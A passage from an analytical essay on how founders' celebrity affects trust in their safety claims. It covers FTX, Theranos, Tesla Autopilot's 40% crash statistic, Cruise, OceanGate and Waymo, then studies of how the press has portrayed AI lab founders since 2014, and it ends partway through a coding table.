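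Sequoia Capital, an investor in FTX, published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried on its website that September. It recounts a video call during which Bankman-Fried was playing a video game and a Sequoia partner typed "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER" into the chat. Sequoia took the profile down after FTX collapsed.

Bankman-Fried also became one of the most prominent voices on cryptocurrency in Washington. He testified before the House Financial Services Committee in December 2021 and before the agriculture committees of both chambers in 2022. At the first hearing, Tom Emmer, a Minnesota Republican, thanked him for explaining the guardrails at FTX. Bankman-Fried supported a Senate bill that would have given most oversight of cryptocurrency trading to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller agency than the Securities and Exchange Commission. The bill had not passed when FTX failed. He also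 gave around $40 million to political campaigns in the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats, so any influence he had on lawmakers may have come from his money as much as from his image.

FTX's terms of service said that customers kept ownership of their digital assets. But many customers' dollar deposits went to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Wang later testified that he had altered FTX's software so that Alameda, unlike other traders, could withdraw far more than it had deposited. Customers couldn't have noticed, because their screens still showed the right balances.

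On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Many of the assets were FTT, a token that FTX itself had created, so Alameda's assets would lose much of their value if people lost confidence in FTX. Four days later the head of Binance, a larger exchange, said it would sell its FTT. On 7 November Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." He added that FTX had enough to cover all client holdings. The next day FTX stopped most withdrawals, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing.

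FTX customers asked to withdraw around $6 billion in three days, by far the fastest loss of confidence of the three cases. This is an imperfect measure of trust in Bankman-Fried, because when an exchange may not have enough money for everyone, even a customer who still believes the founder is better off withdrawing early in case others don't believe him.

Days after FTX's bankruptcy, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried in an exchange of messages whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, and he agreed that a lot of it had. On 2 November 2023, a year after CoinDesk's report, a jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. A judge later sentenced him to 25 years.

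### What fame contributed

All three companies could point to something that looked like an outside check, and all three had some control over it.

| | Check the company could influence | What exposed the problem | How fast confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Test samples run on other firms' machines | Former employees, a newspaper, then federal inspectors | Walgreens left after about eight months |
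| Facebook | Privacy assessments by a firm it hired | A former Cambridge Analytica employee and two newspapers | From 79% to 27% within about a year, with little change in use |
| FTX | Audits by firms it hired | A leaked balance sheet and a rival | Withdrawals stopped after six days |

Even people who wanted more than a founder's word could find reassurance, because auditors had approved FTX's accounts. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged one of those auditors with misrepresenting how well its audits followed professional standards.

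Hero framing probably helped to delay scrutiny. Parloff had the right question in May 2014 but dropped it, and his profile would have been very different if it had included the answers. Sceptical pathologists had little chance of countering a story about a teenager who had changed medicine. Holmes also gained prestige with very little new evidence about the blood tests. Famous directors made her credible to Fortune, the Fortune profile then went to potential investors, and each new investor raised the valuation that the next profile could report.

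The case is weaker for Facebook. Seven years earlier, regulators had accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, and journalists had criticised it throughout. Users may have trusted it because it worked and their friends were there.

Elizabeth Holmes admitted that she had personally added the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies to reports praising Theranos's technology, and the companies' representatives testified that they had not authorised this. According to Nguyen, it mattered to investors that large independent companies appeared to vouch for the device. These investors weren't relying on Holmes's charisma alone, since they thought someone had checked the technology. Her reputation may explain why they didn't call Pfizer to confirm.

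Secrecy and money also did much to keep these assurances from being checked. Trade-secret claims kept reporters out, and a lawyer for Theranos threatened to sue the widow of one of its scientists after she spoke to Carreyrou. Venture capitalists can afford to be wrong often. A fund that puts equal sums into 20 companies doubles its money if 19 fail and one grows fortyfold, so missing the one success costs much more than backing another failure. An investor who insists on a slow inspection may lose the place to someone who doesn't. Patients and depositors had no share in such gains. Greive (2021), in *The myth of the founder is seductive and corrosive*, complains that those who invest in and promote a founder seldom face questions when the company fails, and points out that Balwani seems to have driven Theranos as much as Holmes did.

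### Cases chosen because they failed

People group Theranos with FTX because both ended in disaster, and Facebook's 2018 scandal is famous for a similar reason. Cases chosen for their bad outcomes can't show how often admired founders' assurances hold, and a listener needs that rate to judge how likely the next assurance is to be true.

Suppose that 1,000 companies each give one assurance that outsiders can't check, that 100 of the companies have celebrated founders, and that 5% of the assurances are false in both groups. Celebrated founders would then account for 5 false assurances and obscure founders for 45. If journalists write at length about all 5 but only 3 of the 45, most of the famous scandals will involve a celebrated founder, even though celebrated founders were no less truthful than anyone else. The 95 celebrated founders whose assurances held would get no coverage for it.

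The bias might also run the other way. Holmes's fame helped attract the reporter who exposed her, and false assurances from less famous companies may never come to light.

A fairer test would choose founders by their fame at the start and follow them over time. Researchers could take everyone on the 2006 list of young entrepreneurs that included Holmes, or on Fortune's 2014 list of business people of the year. They could then record each specific assurance these founders gave and see how many proved accurate over the next ten years. They would need to compare them with less famous founders in the same industries. The sample would also include companies that make checking easy, as Waymo does by publishing data on its driverless cars' crashes. Malmendier and Tate did something similar with award-winning chief executives, but they measured companies' performance and accounts. Nobody seems to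 have done a similar study of safety claims.

The three cases still show how a false assurance can survive, and one well-documented case is enough for that. They also allow comparisons between claims by the same company, so the founder's fame is the same for each claim. Theranos truthfully said its prices were low, and it posted them online, where anyone could compare them with a hospital bill. It also submitted its herpes test to the FDA, which cleared it in July 2015. Its claims about its other tests, which it kept from outsiders, collapsed. Even this comparison is flawed, because a company has less reason to lie about something anyone can look up.

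## Tesla, Cruise and OceanGate: founders' claims about physical safety, 2014–2026

Anyone with the right records can count car crashes, and engineers can test whether a submersible's hull will hold, so a founder's reputation should matter less for claims about these than for claims about secret blood tests. Elon Musk at Tesla, Kyle Vogt at the driverless taxi company Cruise and Stockton Rush at the submersible company OceanGate all made safety claims that outsiders eventually checked, though often only after someone had died.

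### Musk and Autopilot

Musk started SpaceX in 2002 and joined Tesla as an investor in 2004, a year after its founding. SpaceX's first three launches failed, its fourth reached orbit in 2008, and since 2015 it has landed rocket boosters, some of which it has flown again. Musk earned much of his reputation as a rocket builder in public, because anyone could watch these successes and failures on video. NASA also ran its own certification before it relied on SpaceX to carry astronauts. Admirers may have extended this reputation to his cars through a halo effect, though this is speculation.

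Claims about Tesla's driver assistance were harder to judge. Autopilot, which Tesla released in October 2015, combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road at all times. In a 2017 TED talk, Musk predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla also aired a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming.

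### The 40% figure

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Most of the attention went to a sentence in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) stating that Tesla's crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Musk tweeted it the same day. Although the figure appeared in a regulator's report, Tesla had supplied all the data. According to a footnote, the figure covered every mile driven, whether or not Autopilot was on.

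Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data that February. The agency refused, saying that releasing it would probably harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm sued and got the data 641 days after its request. It published its reanalysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

NHTSA divided the number of crashes that set off an airbag by the number of miles driven. Before Autosteer there were 86 such crashes in 64.8 million miles, or 1.33 per million miles. Afterwards there were 192 in 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million, a rate 39% lower.

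The mileage data was incomplete. Tesla often had no odometer reading from the moment a car received Autosteer, so it gave NHTSA the last reading before installation and the first one after, where it had them. NHTSA counted any miles missing from these records as zero.

| Mileage records | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
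| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| First reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading; NHTSA assumed the car was sold with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

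The third and fourth rows show 18 crashes over zero miles, which is impossible. Leaving out those crashes lowers the rate before Autosteer to 1.05 crashes per million miles and shrinks the improvement from 39% to 22%. The cars in the second row travelled about 59 million miles between the two readings, more than twice the mileage NHTSA counted for them before installation, and NHTSA left all of those miles out. If half of them came before installation and half after, the cars in the first two rows crashed 0.72 times per million miles before Autosteer and 0.75 times after. An even split is arbitrary, but it shows how much the 39% figure depended on mileage nobody had recorded.

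Among the 5,714 cars with exact mileage readings, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Quality Control Systems Corp. doubted even this subset, partly because the cars in it that had driven further were less likely to have crashed, when more driving should make a crash more likely. The data could not show whether Autosteer made crashes more or less common.

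Tesla went on using the figure. After Walter Huang died in a Tesla on Autopilot in March 2018, the company told the public that the government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%. NHTSA then disowned that reading, calling its own calculation a "cursory comparison" and saying that it "did not assess" how well the technology worked (Insurance Journal, 2018). *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, a commentary in The Drive, blamed the figure for ending any momentum towards regulation. If that one writer's opinion is right, the regulator's authority helped Tesla more in this case than Musk's fame did.

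Seven years later the agency reached a much harsher conclusion. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports that 467 of the 956 crashes examined fitted three patterns, such as a Tesla hitting an obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid. Fourteen people died in those 467 crashes. The investigators found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. They attributed much of this gap to the system's design, because Autopilot was easy to switch on, did a lot of the driving and did too little to keep drivers attentive. This design could make drivers overconfident even if they had never heard Musk speak.

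Musk's claims grew in the meantime. In April 2026 he wrote that even if Tesla's self-driving improved safety tenfold and saved 90% of the million people who die on the roads each year, the company would still face lawsuits over the remaining 10%. Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026) lists the reasons why Tesla's published data can't support this:

- Owners use the system mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer than on city streets.
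- Teslas are newer than the average American car, and their owners are a group who crash less anyway.
- Tesla counts a crash only when an airbag or similar restraint goes off, but the national figure includes minor collisions reported to the police.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar at the University of South Carolina, called comparisons between Autopilot's crashes and the national rate "ludicrous on their face" (quoted in Stanford CIS, *Tesla's Dubious Claims About Autopilot's Safety Record*).

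### The driver in the Benavides case

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury ordered Tesla, which had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

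"I trusted the technology too much," McGee told the court, as reported in AP's *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question* (2025). The question was whether people could trust Musk, but the court's record doesn't support the conclusion that his boasting led to Benavides's death. The pre-trial order notes no evidence that McGee had heard or read anything Musk said about the car, and McGee did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy it. His ideas about Autopilot came from information on the car and probably from online videos, including one of people driving without their hands. He knew the car couldn't drive itself, as Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* stresses, but he expected it to stop for a parked car.

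McGee's own experience may have influenced him more. During his three months with the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using it.

Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim before the trial (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025), so the jury decided on the car's design and warnings. Tesla later argued that references to Musk's statements had still misled the jury. Bloom rejected this and upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*,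 2026).

Two California cases came closer to testing whether drivers believed Musk. In the first, a Tesla on Autopilot killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado in 2019. A judge ruled in March 2025 that a jury could decide whether the Tesla's driver had relied on false claims by Musk, according to *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, by the family's lawyers at Singleton Schreiber. In the second, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in 2023, killing the Tesla's driver, and a federal judge let the family pursue claims based on Musk's public statements. Tesla settled both cases before a jury could decide them. It settled the second in September 2026 on confidential terms, as IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

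### The name

Tesla buyers saw the name "Autopilot" even if they had never listened to Musk. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that this name and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department dropped the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing in time to keep its sales licence, then sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

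The DMV case concerned what Tesla's words implied and did not measure how many drivers they misled. But it suggests that a founder's ambitions can reach the public without any coverage of the founder, because owners see the claim in the product name each time they switch the feature on.

### From celebrity to infamy

For years the press cast Musk as a creator. Timothy Pollock told Butcher that Musk acted against type after buying Twitter in 2022. Musk dismissed most of its content moderators, renamed it X and changed its rules in ways that upset many users, and more of the public came to see him as infamous. His support for Donald Trump and for far-right parties abroad added to his infamy. His warnings about AI still got plenty of coverage. When he left his White House role in the spring of 2025, Tesla's sales were falling and the company faced what The Star's *A deadly crash and Musk's exaggerations*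 (2025) called a "brand reputation crisis".

Kenneth Gillingham and three other economists at Yale estimated in 2025 that Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 if not for Musk's partisan politics. Other makers sold more electric and hybrid cars as a result. The buyers Tesla lost still wanted that kind of car, so many of them were probably objecting to Musk rather than the technology.

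Sales figures can't show whether these people also came to think Teslas were less safe, because someone's opinion of Musk may differ from their trust in his cars. Tesla claims 1.1 million subscribers to Full Self-Driving, but according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026), that includes people who bought it outright years ago. Some of them may have changed their minds since. To measure a change in trust, a survey would need to have asked the same people about Musk, Tesla's cars and Autopilot before and after 2022. NASA, meanwhile, kept sending astronauts up in SpaceX capsules because it had tested them itself and had little need to rely on its opinion of Musk.

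### Cruise

Kyle Vogt, who had earlier helped start the video site Twitch, co-founded Cruise in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016. In July 2023, with Vogt as chief executive, Cruise took out full-page newspaper advertisements under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". Unlike Musk, Cruise compared its cars with human drivers in similar conditions. It claimed that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions, and 92% fewer in which they were the main cause.

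On 10 August 2023 a California commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars got in the way of emergency crews.

On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

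The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but poor internet connections seem to have kept some officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA and showed journalists a clip that stopped before it. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting the impression that their car had caused the accident. Because that impression was false, they may have found it easier to feel that they were telling the truth.

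The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Vogt resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the state commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a further $500,000 for that. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

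Cruise's 54% figure may have been accurate, but this fault couldn't have been detected from it, because a collision counts once whether the car then stays still or drives off with someone underneath it. A million miles is also too few for rare failures to appear reliably in the totals. Regulators had to learn about those failures one at a time from Cruise, which preferred to talk about averages.

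### OceanGate

Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate in 2009 to take paying passengers into the deep sea. The hull of its submersible, Titan, was made mainly of carbon fibre. The material is light and strong, but engineers had little experience of how it would withstand repeated dives under extreme pressure. Makers of passenger submersibles usually have them "classed", meaning that an independent organisation checks the design, materials and finished vessel against published standards. OceanGate chose not to have Titan classed. In a 2019 blog post, the company called bringing outsiders up to speed on every innovation before real-world testing "anathema to rapid innovation".

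Rush made the same case in interviews. In 2019 he told Smithsonian magazine that the industry was "obscenely safe" because of its regulations, which had also kept it from innovating. In 2022 he told the journalist David Pogue that "at some point, safety just is pure waste". Rush presented himself as the kind of rebel journalists describe, telling another interviewer that he wanted to be remembered as an innovator and that he had broken some rules to build Titan.

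In 2018, engineers warned OceanGate's co-founder, Stockton Rush, about the safety of its submersible. That January David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report listing serious defects, and OceanGate dismissed him. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and they settled. In March more than three dozen people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning that the company's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Rush replied to another critic that he was tired of people in the industry using safety arguments to stop innovation.

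Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and the four people with him. He evidently believed the hull was safe, since he was piloting the dive, so the problem with his claims about the hull was what Eagly and her colleagues call knowledge bias. He was less reliable about who had checked it. OceanGate advertised help from NASA and Boeing, but after the accident NASA said it had not tested or built Titan, and Boeing said it had not designed or built it.

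The earlier dives seemed to support Rush. Titan had reached the Titanic about 13 times in 2021 and 2022. But a short run of successes rules out very little. If something has worked *n* times out of *n*, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that record (at 95% confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

With 13 dives the upper bound is 21%, so the record could not rule out a one-in-five chance of disaster on each dive. This also assumes that the risk stayed constant. After a dive in July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and sensors then recorded a change in how the hull behaved under pressure, but OceanGate kept diving.

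In August 2025, the US Coast Guard reported that the deaths were preventable and criticised Titan's design, the lack of certification and a workplace where staff feared dismissal for raising concerns. It also found that OceanGate had escaped scrutiny for years through intimidation, exemptions meant for scientific work, and "the company's favorable reputation". This is unusually direct support for the idea that a good image can weaken oversight. However, the Coast Guard did not estimate how much each of the three factors contributed, and it was describing the company's reputation, which is hard to separate from Rush's.

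### Safety claims without a hero

Carmakers make some of their best-supported safety claims without any famous person attached. Eleven manufacturers and NHTSA pooled their data through MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, and found that cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it, and 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles. No single carmaker controlled the result, and an advertiser would probably have left out the modest second figure.

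Waymo makes a bolder claim without a famous founder. It grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, and two joint chief executives have run it since 2021. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. According to Electrek, Waymo publishes peer-reviewed comparisons with people driving on the same roads, and the insurer Swiss Re has also studied its fleet. The checking is not fully independent, because Waymo still chooses where its cars go and supplies the mileage. But an outsider who disagrees with Waymo's choice of human drivers for comparison can choose others and redo the calculation. Nobody could do that with the 40% figure until a court case forced the release of the data.

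Even this many miles are too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. By the same formula, 270 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the average for American drivers of about 1.2. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so Waymo can draw firm conclusions about them much sooner.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, despite the company's good safety statistics, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, according to Carscoops, it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix.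 Regulators could restrict one kind of driving because they could see where the fault lay, and anyone could still examine the rest of the safety record.

Waymo's case doesn't show that the lack of a heroic founder made the company more open. Cruise also published comparisons, under a founder who promoted them, and Tesla has enough data to produce its own. It is also unclear whether crash statistics persuade many people. In an early 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car. Waymo's passengers now take more than half a million rides a week, but they may trust the cars because of a friend's recommendation or an uneventful first trip, without having read any of the studies.

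## How the press has portrayed AI founders since 2014

The laboratories that develop general-purpose AI have had famous founders for most of their history, whereas Waymo built its safety record without one. Since 2014, journalists have told five main stories about these founders. The stories overlap, and some founders have appeared in several. Each gives readers a different reason to believe what a founder says about safety.

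### Prophet, rescuer, scientist, dissenter, builder

The portrayal of founders as prophets took hold in 2014, when Elon Musk began warning about AI in public. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing it was like summoning a demon. Musk had invested in DeepMind but had done no AI research. Readers who took his warnings more seriously because he built rockets were showing a halo effect. The physicist Stephen Hawking, also an outsider to the field, made headlines with a similar warning that December.

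In December 2015, Musk, Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI later said that donors gave roughly $135 million in all. Google had bought DeepMind almost two years earlier, and journalists presented the new laboratory as a safe alternative to letting one corporation control the technology. OpenAI's promise of safety relied on Musk's warnings about AI, because readers who believed them had a reason to welcome the laboratory he was helping to fund.

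Demis Hassabis became the model of the scientist-founder. He was a child chess prodigy and then a games designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. In February 2016 the Guardian headlined a profile of him "The superhero of artificial intelligence: can this genius keep it in check?", as if safety depended on one man's gifts. The next month DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Hassabis's Nobel Prize in 2024 reinforced his image as a scientist.

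Hassabis's reputation rests on better evidence than most founders' reputations do. Millions of people watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol, and independent organisers tested AlphaFold on protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. But these were tests of what the programs could do, and they provide little evidence about whether DeepMind can control a more powerful system. Other people also led the work. David Silver was the lead researcher on AlphaGo, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, led AlphaFold.

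Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic the following year with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. Journalists have portrayed them, and mostly him, as dissenters who left a leading laboratory over safety. The story became widely known only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the two companies began competing for the public's attention. It makes it look as if Amodei sacrificed something to give his warnings, though leaving OpenAI turned out to be very profitable.

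*Time* then named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025. One cover recreated a 1932 photograph of construction workers eating lunch on a steel beam above Manhattan, with Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and four other technology leaders in the workers' places. The image clearly illustrates the complaint that heroic coverage leaves out the people who do the work. However, *Time* chooses people for their influence, good or bad, and here it chose a group, not all of them founders.

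Founders also shape their public image through their own writing. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (ten times as long). Both men disclaim the role of prophet but still predict the future. They describe the arrival of powerful AI as the next step in history, admit risks within an optimistic story, and imply that firms like theirs are indispensable to a good outcome. Barkett thinks personality alone can't explain why two rivals with such different styles converged on this, and attributes it partly to their companies' position. Two essays are thin evidence for that, and a close reading can't show whether they persuaded anyone.

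### Who appears in AI news

In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and two colleagues at Oxford analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied a third of the sources, almost twice as many as universities and six times as many as government, and most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles, though not necessarily as a hero.

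Academics could balance the executives, but journalists turn to very few of them. For a 2019 follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen's team searched 114 major news outlets, going back to 1980, for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most prominent received 76.9% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. More than half of the researchers in each country never appeared. The 16% with ties to industry received 64.8% of the mentions and 18.3% of the citations by other scholars.

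The team counted mentions, not quotations, so these figures don't show whose opinions reached readers. They also don't show that a company's backing makes a researcher famous, because companies hire some researchers who are already famous.

News coverage of AI grew after ChatGPT's launch, and leaders became more prominent in it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzes 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. A program tagged each sentence with the kind of situation it describes, and the tags for leadership and for people making statements became more common. The leadership tag covers presidents and lawmakers as well as executives.

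*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examines New York Times coverage from January to March 2024 and finds that the newspaper drew even more heavily on industry than the British outlets had. Of the people it quoted, 67% worked for commercial technology companies, while only 3.5% of the people it mentioned came from civil society organisations. Its reporters tended to call industry insiders "experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Musk and Altman were among the people it covered most.

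A few names also dominated coverage in 2025. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, put Altman's share of the coverage of AI leaders at 33%, Musk's at 27% and Amodei's at 4%. Amodei's story as a dissenter therefore reached fewer readers than its place in debates about safety would suggest. These shares measure attention, which a founder needs before journalists can make a hero of him, but which is just as useful to someone writing an exposé.

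### How admiring the coverage is

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines the tone of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students coded 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022 on 40 variables. Their agreement on a subset of the articles was generally above 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. Few articles contained grandiose predictions, and these were usually a sentence or two linked to industry figures with a stake in the product. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common.

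The balance between benefits and costs depended heavily on whom the journalist cited:

| People cited | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A stake didn't have to be financial. University researchers describing systems they had built themselves also counted, and they were noticeably positive too.

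The 59-point difference in favourable coverage doesn't measure the effect of quoting a developer, because an article's subject also influences whom it quotes. A report on a new product will usually quote the people who made it, while a report on a wrongful arrest may have no reason to. The last row also includes articles that cite nobody, some of which are probably opinion columns. Journalists can also raise objections without quoting a critic. Among articles that cited only interested parties, costs still dominated in 38% of those in the New York Times, because the reporters voiced their own doubts, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

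Vicsek and colleagues studied articles from before ChatGPT, so they can't say how these newspapers treated Altman once he was famous. Studies of later coverage suggest it was more alarmed. Ryazanov's team sampled 400 sentences that used the language of danger, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. Two people independently judged whether AI was the source of the danger in each sentence. One found that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%.

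Some of that alarm may reflect how negative American news is in general. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to write a one-sentence moral for each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative each article was overall. They estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of those on other subjects.

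The press gave more space to other harms of AI than to the catastrophes Musk warned of. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to summarise the harms reported in a collection of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Social harms came first, followed by harms to people's legal rights. Threats to human existence came fifth of six types, ahead only of environmental damage.

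The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises João Magalhães and Rik Smit's analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. In all three papers, journalists wrote about AI as a dramatic power struggle among governments, corporations, experts and citizens, and compared it with nuclear weapons and climate change. They presented AI as unavoidable, though they treated its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of the big technology companies.

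Barakat found that the New York Times cast founders as both heroes and villains, setting Anthropic against OpenAI, but didn't count how often it did so. The idea that AI is inevitable may also help founders, though less directly. Readers who believe someone will build it regardless have no reason to ask whether anyone should, and are left to choose which founder they would rather have in charge.

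*Framing Generative AI* (2026) comes closest to testing whether journalists credit or blame individuals. It analyzed whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal held responsible for causing and solving ethical problems with AI. The newspapers held society as a whole responsible more often than individuals, which counts somewhat against the idea that they see everything in terms of a few great men. But responsibility for ethical problems is different from credit for achievements, which journalists may be more willing to give founders.

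These studies don't describe uniform hero worship, but they don't rule out hero framing, because almost none of them coded for it. Whether an article is favourable to AI is a separate question from whether it makes a hero of a founder. An article can focus on the dangers of AI and still present the founder as the one person able to handle them, as the Guardian's headline about Hassabis did.

### Coding for heroes

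A researcher could code each article for five features: agency credited to one person, a moral mission, sacrifice, no mention of colleagues and no mention of critics. The table applies these to two examples from journalism. The first is the opening sentence of a news article about Altman, which Ryazanov and colleagues quote as an example. It calls him "the tech titan of the AI age, riding the wave of ChatGPT" and describes ChatGPT as a bot that his company unleashed on the world. The second is Fortune's 2014 profile of Elizabeth Holmes, which isn't about AI but is long enough to code in full.

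| Feature | Question for the coder | Altman, opening sentence | Holmes, Fortune profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency credited to one person | Does the founder's vision, courage or genius explain the company's success? | Partly | Yes |
| Moral mission | Does the founder seem to work for others' good more than for money or power? | No | Yes |
| Sacrifice | Does the article stress what the founder has given up? | No | Yes |
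| Absent colleagues | Does it leave out the other people who did the technical work? | Too short to tell | Partly |
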